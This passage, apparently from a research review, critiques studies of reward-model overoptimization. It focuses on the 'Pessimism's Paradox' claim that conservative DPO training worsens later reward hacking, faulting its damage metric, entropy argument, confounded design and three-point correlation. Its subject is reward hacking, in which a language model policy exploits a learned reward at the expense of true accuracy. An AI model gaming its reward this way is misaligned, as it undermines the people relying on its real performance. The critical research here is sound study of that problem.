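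These scores also depend on stopping at the right time, because quality could still decline once a policy had moved too far. Finding the point of peak quality requires the gold model. Wang and colleagues also used a stronger reward model to calibrate $\delta$ and tune other settings. Developers without a more reliable judge could not follow this procedure. The advantage also may not carry over to larger models.

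### The claim that conservative training backfires

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, claim that conservative offline training makes later reward hacking worse. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of $\beta$. They then trained each version online on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with rewards from three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models. They measured true performance as the share of correct final answers.

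The Goodhart gap is the difference between the learned reward and the accuracy, each divided by its starting value. Damage is the total area where this gap is positive.

| Offline $\beta$ | Reported damage | Mean disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

Sahoo and colleagues' measurements do not support their proposal that a high $\beta$ makes the policy's responses less varied and so leads it into regions where the reward models are unreliable. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's token choices are, was between 0.81 and 0.82 for all three versions after DPO. During online training it rose slightly in the most conservative version, although their proposal implies a fall. That version's responses were also the closest to the reward models' training data.

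The paper's main text states that entropy falls as $\beta$ rises, but the proof in its appendix concludes that entropy rises. In the closed form, a strong penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, so a high $\beta$ need not reduce variety.

The damage measure also has problems. The gap was negative for most of training, which by definition means that accuracy had improved more than the learned reward, relative to their starting values. Sahoo and colleagues interpret it the opposite way, as overestimation by the reward models. At the lowest $\beta$, the gap reached about −3 million, which suggests division by a starting value close to zero. For example, if the first batch contained no correct answers, a later accuracy of 36% would produce a gap of this size.

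The comparison does not isolate the effect of offline training either. $\beta$ also sets the strength of the penalty in the online stage, so any difference in damage could come from offline or online training. For the same spread of log-probability ratios, that penalty was 7.7 times as strong in the most conservative version as in the least conservative one.

Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation between $\beta$ and damage, but it rests on three points, and three unrelated values would fall in increasing order one time in six. They acknowledge that their fitted curve passes exactly through the three points by construction, and that the result needs testing with more values of $\beta$ and other models. Even a cleaner experiment would test only the KL penalty, because DPO has no term that responds to uncertainty about the reward.
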